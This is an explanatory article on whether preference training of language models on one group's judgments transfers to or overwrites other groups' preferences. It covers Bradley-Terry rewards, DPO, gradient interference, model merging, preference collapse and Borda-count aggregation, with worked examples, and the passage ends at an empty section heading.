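# Does training a language model on one group's preferences generalize to other groups or overwrite theirs?

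## What preference training is, and what it would mean to generalize or overwrite

Preference training is the stage of building a language model in which developers adjust it towards responses that people judge better. A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, by assigning probabilities to what comes next. Before preference training, the model has already processed a very large amount of text and can continue almost anything in almost any style. Preference training narrows that range, affecting how long the model's answers are, when it refuses, how formal it sounds, and which way it leans on disputed questions.

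Far fewer people supply the judgments than use the resulting model. HH, a well-known public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, contains 169,352 comparisons but had only 115 annotators, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). What happens to everyone else's preferences depends partly on how many they share with the annotators, and partly on what training does to the preferences they don't share.

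### From judgments to a trained model

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they train the model to imitate good responses that people have written to a set of prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that such responses are expensive to write, and that for qualities like tone or politeness there is often no single correct response to imitate. Comparing two responses is much easier. So in the next step, annotators read two or more model responses to the same prompt and choose the best or rate each one. These choices and ratings are called preference data.

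*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) is one source of such records. It contains 8,011 conversations in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with 21 language models. In one comparison, a participant asked who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, and the participant preferred that answer.

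To learn from many such choices, developers assume that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and that the gap between two rewards fixes how often people choose one response over the other. The usual version of this assumption is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(y1 preferred to y2) = sigmoid(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When two responses have equal rewards, each wins half the time. A response whose reward is 1 point higher wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is 3 points higher wins 95% of the time. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, so comparisons cannot show how good a response is in absolute terms.

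A reward model estimates these hidden scores. Developers typically take a language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it to make the following loss small, where y_w is the response that won the comparison and y_l the one that lost:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Then comes reinforcement learning. The language model in training, which the literature calls the policy, generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Without a brake the policy can drift into text that exploits mistakes in the reward model, so developers charge it for leaving its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective:

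maximize: average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy and π_ref the starting model, usually the one that came out of SFT. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets the price of moving away. The best possible policy under this objective has an exact form:

π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

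The new probability is the old one times a factor that rises steeply with reward, so a response that the starting model almost never gives will stay rare unless its reward is very high. Suppose the starting model gives two responses equally often and annotators favour one of them by 57 to 43, a reward gap of about 0.28. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy gives the favourite roughly 17 times as often as the other. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this step can magnify errors that looked minor in the reward model, and when groups disagree in pooled data, it can make the response a modest majority prefers almost the only one the model gives.

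Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula for the best policy around, so that the reward becomes β · log(π / π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, which leaves a loss that applies to the language model directly:

loss = −log sigmoid(β · [log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))])

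Each update pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected one down, with the most weight on pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. If another group would have chosen the rejected response, the same update pushes the policy away from that group's preference.

Changing all of a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, takes a lot of computing power, so researchers often train low-rank adapters (LoRA) instead. They freeze the original weights, add the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix, and train only those two. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in the original matrix. Removing the adapter restores the earlier model exactly, so "overwriting" in a LoRA experiment refers to the model's behaviour with the adapter on.

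### What groups share and what is their own

Nothing in these formulas records who made the choice. Liu and colleagues spell out the assumption behind this: every annotator follows the same preference mechanism, and disagreement is noise around it. To ask about groups, one has to give each group g its own reward and split it in two:

r_g(x, y) = s(x, y) + d_g(x, y)

The shared component s is what the groups under comparison have in common, and the group-specific component d_g is how group g departs from it. A simple choice for s is the average of the groups' rewards. The split depends on which groups are compared, since a third group may not share everything the first two have in common.

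Suppose a woman asks a model to draft a message declining her elderly uncle's request to borrow her car. People in groups A and B both want the message to be clear. People in group A also want the refusal to be short and plain, but people in group B would find that insulting and want the message to open with thanks, give a reason and apologize. Suppose also that clarity is worth 2 points to everyone, while bluntness adds 1 point for group A and subtracts 1 for group B.

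Before training, the model writes a muddled but deferential message, worth 0 to B. After training on A's judgments, it writes a clear and blunt one, worth 2 − 1 = 1 to B. By the Bradley-Terry formula, people in B would choose the new message over the old one 73% of the time. However, a clear and deferential message would have been worth 2 to them, and the model no longer writes deferential messages. An average score would show an improvement, but the loss appears only on the disagreement set, the test items on which A and B prefer different responses, such as a choice between a blunt message and an equally clear deferential one.

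Real preferences seem to divide roughly like this, though the line is blurry. When Kirk and colleagues asked the PRISM participants how important various traits were in a model, factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged 86 to 89 out of 100, with little spread. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, with widely varying ratings. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, then read the same participants' written answers. Truthfulness came up in 49% of them, and no other value in more than a quarter. But by that some people meant claims with sources, some meant expert consensus, and some meant unpopular views that others would suppress. The answers were short and spontaneous, and people who left a value out did not necessarily reject it. Still, the answers suggest that a preference can look shared mostly because people use the same word for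 it.

### Four things that can happen to group B

Training on A's judgments can leave B in any of four positions, which the uncle's message again illustrates.

| Outcome for B | Refusals before training on A | Refusals after training on A |
|---|---|---|
| B gains | Deferential, muddled | Deferential, clear |
| B is unaffected | Deferential, clear | Deferential, clear |
| B's norm is replaced | Deferential | Blunt |
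| B's norm was never learned | Blunt | Blunt |

Training on A's preferences can make the model better for B (transfer) or worse for B (interference). Displacement is interference in which the model starts to follow A's norm where it used to follow B's. Transfer and displacement can happen together, as in the numerical example, because clarity and deference are separate features of the same message.

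After training, a norm that was replaced looks the same as one the model never learned, because the uncle gets a blunt message in both cases. Telling them apart requires a record of how the model behaved before training. The two cases need different remedies because a replaced norm was probably lost in the training on A, while a missing one may be due to the responses that annotators had to choose from.

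In an example from Zhang and colleagues, some users who write that they are struggling with a loss would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If the model that generates the candidate responses almost never produces the religious reply, annotators can't choose it, and the preference never enters the data. Across 21 models, sets of four sampled responses included one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average. The researchers also fine-tuned models on data sampled this way, using an AI judge instead of annotators to pick the responses with a given value. The models barely moved towards that value.

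The models could produce such responses, though. They included a traditional one 60% of the time when asked in a single prompt for four responses that represent diverse values, and fine-tuning on data from this kind of prompt worked far better. So a model can be capable of expressing a norm that doesn't appear in its ordinary answers. The same may be true after training on one group's preferences displaces another group's norm. For example, a model might write blunt refusals by default but deferential ones on request, which would help only the users who know to ask.

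A model's ability to give a group's answer on request is weak evidence that it has retained the group's actual norm. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked an Anthropic model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. By default, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%. When asked how someone from Russia would respond, it gave that answer a probability of 73.9%, while about 31% of Russians choose it in surveys. What the model had stored about Russians was closer to a caricature than to their opinions.

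### The people behind a group's preferences

Much of the evidence on how groups differ comes from opinion surveys that researchers have adapted for language models. The World Values Survey has asked people about their beliefs and values since 1981. It and the European Values Study interviewed more than 156,000 people in 92 countries and regions between 2017 and 2022, according to the latter's *new dataset versions*. Durmus and colleagues combined 353 World Values Survey questions with 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's global surveys to make GlobalOpinionQA, which compares a model's answers with those of people in each country. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, used 1,498 Pew questions to make OpinionQA, which compares a model's answers with those of 60 demographic groups in the United States.

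Survey answers show what people think about an issue, which is different from what they want a chatbot to write. PRISM and Community Alignment come closer to measuring what they want it to write. Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues collected, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, two thirds of them in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the same responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so the dataset shows where they disagree.

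Researchers can use all of these sources to compute what "Brazilians" or "women" prefer on average, but such averages are crude because each group is a statistical category whose members disagree. In a separate survey of 15,000 people in the same five countries, Zhang and colleagues placed each participant on two scales, from traditional to secular values and from security to self-expression. In every country, a substantial share of people fell into each of the four resulting quadrants. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their country averages leave out this variation. Training that brings a model closer to B's average may therefore serve B's majority but displace the norm of a minority within B.

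An average over the whole population can also hide losses. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting different sets of PRISM participants choose one model for everybody. In the US sample, the model chosen by 100 white participants tended to suit the whole population better than the one chosen by 100 representative participants, but it suited non-white participants less well. Although the simulation involved choosing a model rather than training one, an average can hide losses from training in the same way.

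### When a change counts as a loss

Whether B has lost anything also depends on how a model should respond when people disagree. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three standards. Under Overton pluralism, a model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. Under steerable pluralism, it faithfully answers from a particular perspective when asked. Under distributional pluralism, it gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

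The standards give different results for the model that now refuses the uncle bluntly unless the user asks for deference. By the steerable standard, B has lost nothing, provided that people in B would recognize the deferential version as their own. By the Overton standard, there is a loss, because a user who simply asks for a refusal sees only one way of refusing. The distributional standard measures the size of the loss. If 70% of the population would send the deferential message and the model writes it 5% of the time, the shortfall is 65 percentage points.

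Each standard has a problem. Somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable enough to present. Steering a model by broad labels can produce stereotypes, as in the Russian case. A model that copies how often people hold each opinion will also repeat harmful opinions in proportion to how common they are.

The distributional standard also needs a named population, and the choice of population can change whether a model meets the standard. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other choose a given answer. A hypothetical model that swaps the two figures matches human opinion perfectly over the whole population, at 50%, but is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

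## Shared parameters: when an update for one group helps or harms another

A language model uses the same weights to answer everyone. Training on group A's judgments changes those weights, so it also changes the responses people in group B get, even if nobody from B supplied a judgment. Whether B gains or loses depends on how B's judgments would have changed the same weights.

### The gradient rule

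Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits the data. The gradient of a loss has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. To lower A's loss, training moves the weights θ a small distance against A's gradient g_A, where η is the size of the step:

θ_new = θ − η · g_A

For a small enough step, any loss changes by roughly its own gradient times the change in the weights. For B's loss, that gives:

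change in B's loss ≈ g_B · (θ_new − θ) = −η (g_A · g_B)

The dot product g_A · g_B multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. A step for A also helps B if the dot product is positive and harms B if it is negative.

In a model with only two weights, group A's gradient might be (3, 1). If group B's gradient is (1, 2), the dot product is 3 + 2 = 5, and a training step for A with learning rate η = 0.01 lowers B's loss by about 0.05. If B's gradient is (−1, 1), the dot product is −3 + 1 = −2, and the same step raises B's loss by about 0.02.

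Training on A's data can weaken B's norms even when the product of the two groups' gradients is positive. In the example of the message refusing to lend the uncle a car, one weight might control how clear the message is and another how blunt. More clarity lowers both groups' losses at a rate of 2, while more bluntness lowers A's loss at a rate of 1 and raises B's at the same rate. The gradients are then (−2, −1) for A and (−2, 1) for B, and their product is 4 − 1 = 3. A step on A's data lowers B's loss by 0.03, because the added clarity lowers it by 0.04 and the added bluntness raises it by 0.01. In a real network no single weight stands for bluntness, but the product is still a sum over weights, so a large shared part can hide a smaller conflict, as it can in an average score. Computing B's gradient on the disagreement set alone would reveal the conflict.

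### Gradient surgery

A network trained on several tasks sometimes does worse on one of them than a network trained on that task alone, a problem called negative transfer. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, trace much of it to conflicting gradients, meaning task gradients whose dot product is negative. Conflict alone need not do damage, because a small step along the average gradient still lowers the average loss. They hypothesize that the damage occurs when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss curves sharply, because the larger gradient then dominates the step and the other task's loss ends up higher than a first-order approximation predicts.

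Their remedy, PCGrad, removes the conflicting part of a gradient before the step:

g_A′ = g_A − (g_A · g_B / ‖g_B‖²) g_B

With g_A = (3, 1) and g_B = (−1, 1), the fraction is −2/2 = −1, so g_A′ = (3, 1) + (−1, 1) = (2, 2). The dot product of (2, 2) and (−1, 1) is zero, so the step leaves B's loss unchanged to first order. A's loss falls slightly less, by 0.08 instead of 0.10. When a batch contains data from both tasks, PCGrad projects B's gradient in the same way and adds the two results.

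On a benchmark of 50 simulated robot-arm tasks, a single network learned about 70% of the tasks with PCGrad and fewer than half without it. Separate networks for each task also reached 70%, but needed about 15 million more samples. However, *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step and that its convergence guarantee covers only two tasks. Even with two tasks, training can stall where the gradients are exactly opposed, because the projection then removes both. Yu and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since gradients from random batches are noisy.

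PCGrad would not help with the uncle's message if it compared the two groups' overall gradients. Their dot product is positive, so PCGrad would leave them unchanged, and the update would make the model blunter as well as clearer.

### Many languages in one model

Languages are convenient for studying interference because researchers can train a model on one language, add others and compare the results. In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) trained models of a fixed size on text in 7 to 100 languages, then tested whether the models could tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Going from 7 to 15 languages helped, especially for languages with little text, such as Swahili and Urdu. Adding more languages lowered performance across all languages, and overall accuracy fell from 71.8% with 7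 languages to 67.7% with 100.

Conneau and colleagues called this the curse of multilinguality and attributed it to limited capacity, since each language added to a model with a fixed number of weights leaves less capacity for the others. When they widened the network, a model trained on 30 languages matched the one trained on 7. An even wider model trained on 100 languages still performed worse, which they attributed to keeping the vocabulary the same size.

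In *On Negative Interference in Multilingual Models*, Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov (2020) looked inside the network for the cause of interference between languages. They paired each of six languages with English and compared the bilingual models with models trained on one language. On a test of finding names in text, five of the six languages did worse in the bilingual model. Telugu lost the most with only about 300,000 sentences, so interference also affects languages with little data. Swahili gained, apparently because its single-language model had overfitted a tiny corpus. When they cut the French and Russian data to 100,000 sentences each, those languages also gained from being paired with English.

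They also compared gradients during training. Early on, Arabic and English gradients had a negative cosine (their dot product divided by the product of their lengths), as did French and English gradients, while gradients from two batches of English text had a positive one. The researchers then gave each language its own feed-forward layers, one of the main components of the network, and shared the rest. The table shows average scores for finding names. In the last column, the models learned the task from English examples only.

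| Model | Trained and tested in the same language | Trained in English, tested in another language |
|---|---|---|
| One language | 86.9 | not applicable |
| Two languages, all weights shared | 84.7 | 57.4 |
| Two languages, separate feed-forward layers | 86.5 | 13.8 |
| Two languages, small separate layers trained to help the shared weights | 86.1 | 61.5 |

Separate layers removed most of the interference but also most of the transfer. The method in the last row did better on both counts because the researchers trained the language-specific layers to make the shared weights work well for every language. Preferences probably involve a similar trade-off. Entirely separate weights for A and B would protect B's deferential refusals, but B would no longer benefit from what the model learns about clarity from A's judgments.

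### What scale changes

Adding languages to a model's training data does less harm in larger models. Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023), in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, trained over 10,000 small models, none with more than 45 million weights, on some 250 languages. Adding moderate amounts of text in other languages improved results for languages with little data, by as much as adding up to 33% more text in the same language. Results for languages with plenty of data got worse, in some cases by as much as removing over 85% of their text. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 experiments on models with 10 million to 8 billion weights and found that the penalty for adding languages shrinks as models grow.

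Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, found that adding languages did almost no harm to English performance in models with 3 billion weights. They kept the English text at 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and raised the number of languages from 25 to 400. With the other languages in their natural proportions, the loss on English was 2.678 with either 25 or 400 languages. They also varied the share of English. When the total amount of text was fixed, the loss on other languages began to rise once English passed about 40%. When they instead added English to a fixed amount of text in other languages, English could reach 60% without harming them. Some apparent interference therefore occurs because one group's data replaces another's.

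Crowding out explains only part of the harm. In *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026), which studies models that read text as images, adding languages lowered scores on all five benchmarks even though the data and computation for each language stayed constant. A larger model more than recovered the losses. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026), which studies turning informal spellings into standard ones, reports a fall of about 40% by the twelfth language, even though the total data grew with each addition.

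Limited model capacity may not make such losses unavoidable. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the capacity a model needs to keep its internal representations of many languages well organized grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages. Doubling that number would add a fixed amount to the capacity needed, not double it. The paper still measures a curse in trained models, and its size varies with data, computation and the method of evaluation. The proof concerns how a model could arrange its representations, not whether training produces that arrangement, which is the subject of the gradient rule.

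The gradient rule also predicts that interference should be roughly mutual, because g_A · g_B is the same in either order. In ATLAS, Longpre and colleagues scored how much training on one language helps or harms another, measuring 80 pairs directly and estimating the rest. Consistent with the prediction, the scores were mostly similar in both directions, though less so for distantly related languages. Pairs with a common script averaged −0.23 and other pairs −0.39, where zero means no effect, so pairs with a common script interfered less but still interfered on average.

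### Adding separately trained changes together

Interference can also arise between models that never shared a training run. Suppose two copies of a model start with weights θ_0, and one trains on A's data and the other on B's. The change in each copy's weights is its task vector, τ_A = θ_A − θ_0 or τ_B = θ_B − θ_0. Merging adds a scaled combination of the two to the original weights:

θ_merged = θ_0 + c(τ_A + τ_B)

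Developers merge models to combine specialized skills without retraining, and they could merge models trained on different groups' preferences in the same way. The first-order rule is less reliable for merging because a task vector sums the weight changes from many training steps and may be too large for the approximation to hold.

*Learning Not to Interfere* (Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues, 2026) shows how much harm merging models can do. Adding the task vectors of seven models trained on other image tasks to a model that read house numbers cut its accuracy from 97.6% to 41.0%. Ordinary training had improved each of the seven on its own task but had not constrained how it handled other images. When the researchers first retrained the seven to behave like the original model outside their own tasks, accuracy fell only to 94.9%.

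The harm depends on the inputs as well as the weights. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Whoever Started the Interference Should End It*, define interference for task B in one layer as the average of ‖(τ_merged − τ_B)x‖² over that layer's inputs x on task B, where τ_merged and τ_B are the changes to the layer's weights from merging and from fine-tuning on B alone. A large weight change from another task can therefore do little harm if it barely changes the layer's output on B's inputs.

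Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, measured this dependence in language models. They merged pairs of adapters and compared each merged model's next-word probabilities with those expected if the adapters' separate effects added up. They reported the discrepancy as a percentage of the model's total change from the base model. On coding prompts, the discrepancy was 6.0 percentage points larger for a merge of code and safety adapters than for a merge of code and mathematics adapters. On mathematics prompts, the difference was 0.1 points. Before training the adapters for several new pairs, they also predicted which pairs would interfere more. All eight predictions were right, although the design was too small to rule out chance at the usual 5% level.

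The measured difference between the two merges depended on the prompt format. On a set of public coding prompts, it was 6.9 points. When the researchers put the same prompts into the template used to train the adapters, it fell to 0.3, and in a chat template the adapters had never seen, it was 12.5. A developer who tests a merged model only in the training format could therefore miss the interference. The difference shrinks in that format partly because the training template magnifies each adapter's own effect, which makes the discrepancy a smaller share of the total. But the interference remains and can show up when users write in another format. The difference between the merges was also larger in a model with 7 billion weights than in one with 1.5 billion, which is hard to explain by a shortage of capacity alone.

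Outright collapse is easier to predict. In *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) merged a mathematics model and a coding model that averaged 61.5 and 64.8 on six benchmarks. The merged model averaged 49.5, while the base model averaged 68.0. To predict such failures, they compute the variance of the task vectors at each weight. If one model's training changes a weight by 0.2 and the other's changes it by −0.2, the average change is zero but the variance is 0.04. A score based on this variance flagged five of seven destructive merges and none of fifteen harmless ones. Twelve of fourteen predictions made before testing were correct.

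Measures of how often the specialists changed a weight in opposite directions had the reverse of the expected relationship with merge quality. The overall size of the changes separated good merges from bad about as well as the variance did, so the score may mostly detect how far the specialists have moved from the base model. That would limit its use for preferences, because a small change in the weights could make refusals blunt, and the six benchmarks would not measure this.

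Researchers also disagree about whether the angle between task vectors predicts how well models merge. In *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, McClendon (2026) merged a model trained on easier tasks with one trained on harder tasks from the same benchmark. Their task vectors were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.06 to 0.10, and the merged models did about as well as one trained on both sets, although the test set of 168 tasks was too small to detect small differences. McClendon notes that Xiong and colleagues made a merged model collapse by raising the cosine, whereas Marczak and colleagues found that cosine only weakly predicts the benefit of merging.

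### Limited capacity and contradictory labels

People in groups A and B can send exactly the same prompt and want opposite responses. Training on several languages need not create this conflict, even though the languages share a limited number of weights. The words of a Swahili sentence show that the continuation should be in Swahili, so a model with enough capacity can learn to continue both Swahili and English. Yu and colleagues likewise give their network a code that identifies the task.

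The DPO loss makes the difference precise. Take a pair in which A prefers the blunt message and B the deferential one, and let m be how strongly training has shifted the policy towards the blunt one, with β included. A's loss is −log sigmoid(m), and B's is −log sigmoid(−m). If ∇m is the gradient of m, the groups' gradients are:

g_A = −sigmoid(−m) · ∇m

g_B = sigmoid(m) · ∇m

These gradients point in exactly opposite directions whatever the size of the network. PCGrad stalls in this case, and random batches do not help because the conflict is within a single pair. If the two groups supply equal numbers of judgments, their average loss is lowest at m = 0, where it equals log 2 (about 0.69), and adding parameters cannot lower it further.

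If the model is told which group it is answering, m can take one value for A and another for B, and values of 5 and −5 bring the average loss down to about 0.007. Capacity then matters again, because the model has to store both norms and the rule for choosing between them.

Real prompts fall somewhere in between. The user might write in a language common in B, mention a city, or address the uncle by a respectful title. A larger model may be better at picking up such hints, but a hint about someone's group is only weak evidence of what that person wants.

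## When groups disagree in one dataset: why one side wins

A standard reward model's input does not include who made each judgment, so the model must use the same pair of scores for groups A and B even when they disagree about which of two responses is better.

### One reward for two groups

Let y1 be the blunt message to the uncle and y2 the deferential one. Suppose people in group A supply 70% of the judgments and choose y1 with probability 0.9, while people in group B supply the other 30% and choose y1 with probability 0.1. In the pooled data, y1 wins with probability:

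P(y1 preferred to y2) = 0.7 · 0.9 + 0.3 · 0.1 = 0.66

The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the reward model predicts exactly this win rate, which requires a reward gap of:

r(y1) − r(y2) = log(0.66 / 0.34) ≈ 0.663

The two numbers nearly match by coincidence. The model would learn a gap of about 2.2 from A's judgments alone and about −2.2 from B's alone. The pooled gap corresponds to a mild preference for bluntness, which nobody in either group has.

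Reinforcement learning then exaggerates this mild preference. If β is 0.1 and the starting model gives both messages equally often, the ideal policy makes y1 exp(0.663 / 0.1), or roughly 760, times as likely as y2. The model then writes the blunt message about 99.9% of the time, even though group B, which preferred the other message, supplied 30% of the judgments.

### From a majority to near-unanimity

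*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the general rule. If the starting model is equally likely to give either response, the odds of y1 under the ideal policy are its odds in the data raised to the power 1/β. Developers usually choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the exponent is usually between 10 and 100.

| Judgments that favour y1 | Answers that are y1, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
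|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 66% | 66% | 99.9% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme case "preference collapse" and stress that a better reward model would not prevent it. In the example, the reward model reproduces the 66% perfectly, and the optimization that follows introduces the distortion. The policy matches the data only if β is 1 and the starting model gives the answers equal probability.

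Starting models usually favour one response over another. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B, the model often assigned one a far higher probability than the other, possibly because longer responses have much lower probabilities. The pooled reward multiplies the odds of the blunt message by 760, whatever the starting odds. If the starting model writes the blunt message 1% of the time, the trained model writes it 88% of the time. But if the starting model favours the deferential message by 10,000 to 1, the trained model writes the blunt one only 7% of the time, so the majority loses even though the reward favours its choice.

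These figures describe the best possible policy, which real training may not reach. Stopping early reduces the distortion, though Xiao and colleagues point out that the target remains biased. The effect also occurs in practice, and not only in opinions. When Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-trained model for short stories about a doctor and a close relative, the doctor often had the same name and relationship to the patient from story to story.

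They trace the problem to the KL penalty, which both keeps the policy close to the starting model and keeps the answers varied. Their method controls these two effects separately, so a developer can increase variety without changing how strongly the policy is held to the starting model. At one setting, the policy reproduces the pooled 66% from an even start. In their experiments, however, quality began to fall before they reached that setting, and the best results lay between it and standard training. Exact matching would also be an odd outcome for users, since those in both groups would get a deferential message at random about a third of the time.

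Some developers remove the minority's judgments even earlier. When several people judge the same pair, developers commonly keep only the majority's choice, which turns a 66% majority into 100% before the reward model trains on it. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes the natural alternative, soft labels, which record the proportion of annotators on each side. A soft label keeps the 66% majority at 0.66, but the policy can still collapse to the majority's choice.

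### Strength of feeling

Pooling also loses most of the information about how strongly people prefer one response. Suppose 65% of judges favour y1 by 1.386 reward units and 35% favour y2 by 6. People in the first group choose y1 80% of the time, and people in the second almost never do:

pooled probability of y1 = 0.65 · 0.80 + 0.35 · 0.0025 ≈ 0.52

average reward gap = 0.65 · 1.386 − 0.35 · 6 ≈ −1.2

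The reward model ranks y1 first, although y2 has the higher average reward. With β at 0.1 and a starting policy equally likely to write either response, the trained policy writes y1 about 70% of the time, whereas a policy trained on the average reward would almost always write y2. The two rankings differ because a judgment can count for at most one win, however strong the preference behind it. If the minority's preference were half as strong, 3 units instead of 6, the pooled probability that y1 wins would rise only from 0.521 to 0.537, but the average reward gap would shrink from −1.2 to −0.15.

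*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a hypothetical case in which a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These customers would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. Most users gain a little convenience, but low-income students lose information they need to work out how to afford college.

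Average reward can favor whoever has the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. It is also unclear whether rewards measure how strongly people feel. In the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 6 between two responses means that someone chooses the same one 99.8% of the time, but that person might barely care and just always pick the shorter text.

In the first example, where both groups feel equally strongly, average reward would not have helped group B either. The average gap is 0.7 · 2.2 − 0.3 · 2.2 ≈ 0.88, larger than the pooled gap of 0.66, so the blunt message would win by more.

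Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, found a similar problem in a proposal for how self-driving cars should settle moral dilemmas. The proposal represents each person's preferences as a vector of weights on features of the outcome, then averages the vectors. In their model of two internally uniform groups, the minority wins a smaller share of disputed cases than its share of the population, and the gap grows as the groups' preferences diverge. By their geometry, a 30% minority wins about 26% of disputes when the two groups' vectors are at right angles and about 13% when they are 150 degrees apart.

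### A hidden Borda count

With only two responses, training on pooled preferences favours the one that people prefer more often. With three or more, it ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how often it beats a randomly drawn rival. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this for reward models that have unlimited data and can give each response any score.

Halpern and colleagues give a short version of the proof. Where the loss is lowest, its derivative with respect to each response's reward is zero, so the response's average predicted win rate equals its average observed win rate. Raising a reward always raises the predicted rate, so the response with the higher observed rate must have the higher reward. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to DPO, where responses are ranked by how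 much training raises their probability.

The Borda count rewards broad acceptability, as an example from Shirali and colleagues illustrates. Three equally large groups judge summaries:

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average reward, but they beat each of the others 50.3% of the time, so they rank first. Starting from equal probabilities with β at 0.1, the pooled policy writes them 36% of the time, compared with about 2% for a policy trained on average reward. Whether this is a fault depends on what the shared model is for. A compromise that nobody strongly dislikes may be right for a public service, but favouring compromises also means favouring bland responses over ones that some people would love.

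A response's Borda score also depends on which other responses are in the dataset. In another of their examples, two groups of equal size have different favourites, and a third response is nobody's first choice. Raising that third response's share of the candidates from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the two favourites, even with unlimited data. According to Halpern and colleagues, near-duplicates can also reverse the order, so the number of paraphrases a model happens to generate can affect which group's norm ranks higher.

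Shirali and colleagues looked for such reversals in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned toward neither party. The Borda count ranked the third of the four answers first, although each group ranked it second or third. Average reward was highest for "not at all likely", the Republicans' first choice. A modest change in how often each answer appeared as a candidate was enough to change the Borda winner.

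### What anonymous comparisons cannot reveal

A better algorithm could not recover average reward from the same data. The population in which 65% favour y1 by 1.386 and 35% favour y2 by 6 has the same pooled win rate for y1, 0.521, as one in which everybody favours y1 by 0.084. Anonymous comparisons of y1 and y2 therefore cannot distinguish the two populations. But average reward favours y2 in the first and y1 in the second, so an algorithm that chooses correctly for one population will choose the wrong response for the other.

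Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a result of this kind for people who always choose the response they value more. Shirali and colleagues extended it to any model in which the probability of a choice changes continuously with the reward gap. One of their proofs multiplies everyone's rewards by a large number, then adds enough indifferent people to keep the average the same. The pooled judgments approach coin flips whatever the average was, so they can no longer be used to tell which response has the higher average reward.

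The two populations above can be told apart if the data links each person's judgments, even without names or demographic labels. If each person judges the pair twice, with independent errors, about 42% of the divided population choose y1 both times, compared with 27% of the uniform one. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify how preferences are distributed.

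### Predicting a range of rewards

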